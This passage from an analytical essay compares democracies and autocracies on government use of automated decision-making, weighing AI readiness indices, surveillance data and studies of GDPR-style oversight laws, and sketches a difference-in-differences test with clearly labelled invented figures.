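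Secrecy probably lowered the figure for autocracies. Feldstein left out eight countries where the evidence was too thin, among them Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan. A few such omissions could greatly affect the comparison, because if 25 countries counted as closed autocracies, the 14-percentage-point gap between them and liberal democracies would amount to only three or four countries.

*The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022), an update that also counted social media monitoring, found AI surveillance in 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. The world then had about as many democracies as autocracies, so democracies were still slightly more likely to use it. The index is good evidence that democracies also want these tools. It is much weaker evidence about how governments delegate decisions to AI, and most oversight mandates are rules on benefits and loans, which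 have little to do with whether a city buys cameras.

### Comparing rich countries with rich countries

Comparing all democracies with all autocracies partly compares rich countries with poor ones. The broadest recent data for separating regime type from wealth come from the consultancy Oxford Insights, for which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) rated 195 governments on their readiness to use AI. One of their six scores, for public sector adoption, reflects whether digital policy encourages agencies to test AI, whether agencies expand the systems that work, and how well the government delivers services online. This score can be used to compare countries of similar wealth, but it does not count decisions made without a human.

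The table shows simple averages of that score, out of 100, for four groups.

| Group | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 EU members | 77.7 | Romania, 55.7 | Estonia, 99.6 |
| Six rich democracies elsewhere (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, United States) | 78.4 | New Zealand, 64.3 | United States, 92.9 |
| Six Gulf monarchies | 75.8 | Kuwait, 51.4 | United Arab Emirates, 97.3 |
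| Five Central Asian autocracies | 43.3 | Turkmenistan, 8.1 | Kazakhstan, 73.6 |

The Gulf monarchies score about as well as the EU, whose members are nearly all democracies, while the Central Asian autocracies score far lower. Together, the two groups of autocracies score lower than the EU, but much of that gap probably reflects money and administrative capacity rather than type of government.

The spread within each group is more informative than the averages. Romania and Estonia are 44 points apart, even though Article 22 applies in both. The United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, both rich Gulf oil monarchies, are 46 points apart. Finland scores higher than Sweden (81.8 to 73.8) despite having much stricter rules on which decisions an agency may automate. Either oversight law has little influence on this score, or other influences hide its effect.

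Hungary is a slightly better comparison because it is an electoral autocracy under the same EU law as its democratic neighbours. It scores 82.6, higher than all five EU countries on its borders, though Austria is only a point behind. EU law cannot explain Hungary's lead. However, one country is weak evidence, and a more centralised government may simply find it easier to build online services.

### What else raises or lowers the scores

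Wealth does not fully explain differences in adoption. A World Bank paper on AI preparedness describes how poorer countries such as Rwanda and Ghana have made progress through investment and coherent policy, and Rwanda's adoption score of 53.6 is above Kuwait's. None of the ten lowest-scoring countries is a democracy, but several, such as South Sudan and Libya, have recently been through civil war. Governments that do not control their territory have more urgent problems than automating administrative decisions.

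Digital records matter because software cannot decide a claim without data. Norway's automatic child benefit, for example, depends on electronic birth registration. An agency with paper birth records would have to employ people to type them in, regardless of the country's laws or type of government.

Each decision costs more in a country with fewer people. If a system costs €2 million to build, an agency with a million claims a year spends €2 a claim in the first year, and an agency with 10,000 claims spends €200. That may be one reason why Andorra, Monaco and San Marino, which are rich but tiny, score between 20 and 26. Barbados, a small democracy, scores only 6.2.

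Secrecy can make a country's score too low or too high. China scores 49.0, well below Uganda's 70.8, which is hard to believe given how widely Chinese police and courts use automation. Iida and colleagues acknowledge that China's position probably understates its abilities, because outsiders have little access to data on what the government has deployed. Governments that want to look modern can score too high, because they announce every project and researchers can seldom check whether it works.

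Changes over time are no easier to interpret. China rose from 23rd in the overall ranking in the 2024 edition to 8th in the 2025 edition, but Oxford Insights had redesigned the index in between. The older editions covered readiness to use AI in public services, while the new one also covers AI in the wider economy and society. Part of China's rise may therefore come from the new method.

Two sources can also rank the same country very differently. France has the third-highest adoption score in the Oxford Insights data, just behind the United Arab Emirates, but came last in the Public First survey. Both results could be right, because a state can have strong central programmes and good online services while its ordinary staff have no approved chatbot and little enthusiasm for one. Someone who had seen only one of these sources could confidently reach the wrong conclusion about whether France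 is slow to adopt AI.

### The dispute over whether democracies are too slow

The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage* argues that authoritarian states have an advantage in AI because they can direct money and effort through state-owned companies and sovereign wealth funds, and because public opinion there is more favourable to AI. The political scientist Filgueiras compared countries using a method that looks for combinations of conditions associated with an outcome, and found that authoritarian countries did better at AI development. He drew on an index of developing and transition countries that leaves out long-established Western democracies such as Germany, so his result does not show that authoritarian countries such as China outperform them. Both sources are also mainly about building an AI sector, which a government can subsidise while still having officials make decisions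 such as who receives a pension.

The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU Needs to Reform the GDPR to Remain Competitive* (2019) argued that the GDPR penalised automated decision-making and that the EU should stop this if it wanted to thrive. The same think tank later commissioned the Public First survey, which Euronews (2026) reported as a sign that a cautious and risk-averse Europe had left many public servants without AI tools that their counterparts elsewhere were using. The survey supports the claim about tools, at least for France and Germany, but it doesn't show that the GDPR is the reason. Japan, which is outside the EU, scored almost the same as those two countries.

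Other researchers, however, share Feldstein's finding that regime type predicts little. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan tested whether autocracies import AI from China and democracies import it from the United States, and found that both suppliers export to both kinds of regime. PRIO similarly notes that Chinese surveillance equipment has attracted both Myanmar's junta and democratic Indonesia. It adds that even in China, political control still depends on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police, which AI has supplemented but not replaced.

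This second group has better evidence on who acquires AI. But the reversal claim could be true even if regime type predicts little about purchases, because two governments could buy the same fraud detection system and only one might require an official to investigate every flag. The first group's argument about speed is plausible, but the group has almost no evidence about decisions.

Public opinion may explain some of what both sides attribute to institutions. Kiss and Rosa-García, in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used surveys from 47 countries and found that people in more democratic countries trusted and accepted AI less. The association weakened but persisted when they controlled for other differences between countries. If voters distrust AI, a government may hesitate to use it and may also pass a law that restricts it. An observer could then easily blame the law for a delay that voters'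 distrust would have caused anyway.

### Studies of what a law does to adoption

To find the effect of an oversight law, researchers need to know what agencies would have done without it. No published study appears to have estimated this for government decisions, and the closest work is about companies.

Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022) studied German firms before and after the GDPR took effect. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a less affected group from the change in a more affected one to remove anything that affected both equally, such as a recession. They found that the GDPR increased innovation activity but shifted it away from radical innovation, which is mixed evidence on whether regulation slows firms down. The study covers the GDPR as a whole, including its rules on consent, security and record-keeping, so it doesn't estimate the effect of Article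 22. Its findings may also not apply to government agencies such as welfare offices, which don't face competitors or the same fines.

In a 2025 student thesis at Central European University, Ion set up the same kind of comparison for business use of AI in France and the United Kingdom, which have similar economies and increasingly different AI rules. The choice of countries is sensible, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a difference that appeared by 2025 could at most reflect firms preparing for them. Because the comparison covers only two countries, a French tax credit or a British spending cut could produce the same gap.

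### A test that could find the effect

The British reform of February 2026 offers the best opportunity so far, because it dropped the requirement for a specific law only for decisions that use no sensitive data. Researchers could compare those decisions with the ones the reform left mostly unchanged, in the same country and under the same government.

Researchers would first have to choose decisions for which the law actually changed. National social security would be a poor choice, because an Act of 1998 already let computers make many of its decisions. A council's discount for low-income households would be better. The researchers would then match English councils with Irish authorities that handle similar cases, since Article 22 still applies in Ireland. The matched authorities should have similar caseloads, budgets and digital records, and the share of their decisions made by software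 should have been rising at a similar rate before 2026.

Suppose the records gave the following shares of decisions made without a human. The numbers are invented.

| Decisions | Before the reform | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, income data only | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Irish, income data only | 40% | 48% | +8 points |
| English, health data | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
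| Irish, health data | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

Automation of the income-based decisions rose by 12 points more in England than in Ireland. But automation of decisions based on health data, for which authorities still needed a law, also rose by 2 points more in England. Something other than the reform, perhaps a tighter budget, must have caused that difference. Subtracting those 2 points leaves 10 points as the estimated effect of removing the old rule.

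Besides the share of decisions made without a human, researchers would need the staff time per decision and the proportion of recommendations that reviewers changed, because the share alone doesn't reflect how much work people put into each decision. Suppose officials who once spent half an hour on each claim now approve each one in a minute. If a new law then lets the office drop the approvals, the share jumps from zero to 100 per cent, even though about 97 per cent of the human work had already disappeared while the mandate was in force. Agencies could supply both additional measures from the logs of their case-handling software, if they were willing.

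Something else could have changed at the same time as a single country's reform, so researchers would want to repeat the analysis for other legal changes, such as Sweden's in 2018, South Korea's in 2021 and Finland's in 2023. These are harder to use as evidence, because legislatures often pass such laws when agencies have already automated or are about to. A simple before-and-after comparison for Finland's tax office, for example, would show hardly any effect. Agencies may also delay a system while they wait for a bill to pass, which would make the law seem to have increased automation more than it did.

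Even a perfect study of this kind would show only how much a mandate slows a democracy. To test the whole reversal claim, researchers would also need the same records from autocracies, for decisions that both kinds of state make in large numbers. Traffic fines are a promising choice because nearly every country issues them, cameras supply similar evidence everywhere, and Chinese courts and police have already left some record of who checks the pictures. Researchers could compare how many seconds officials in Henan and Hamburg spend on each fine, and how often they cancel one.
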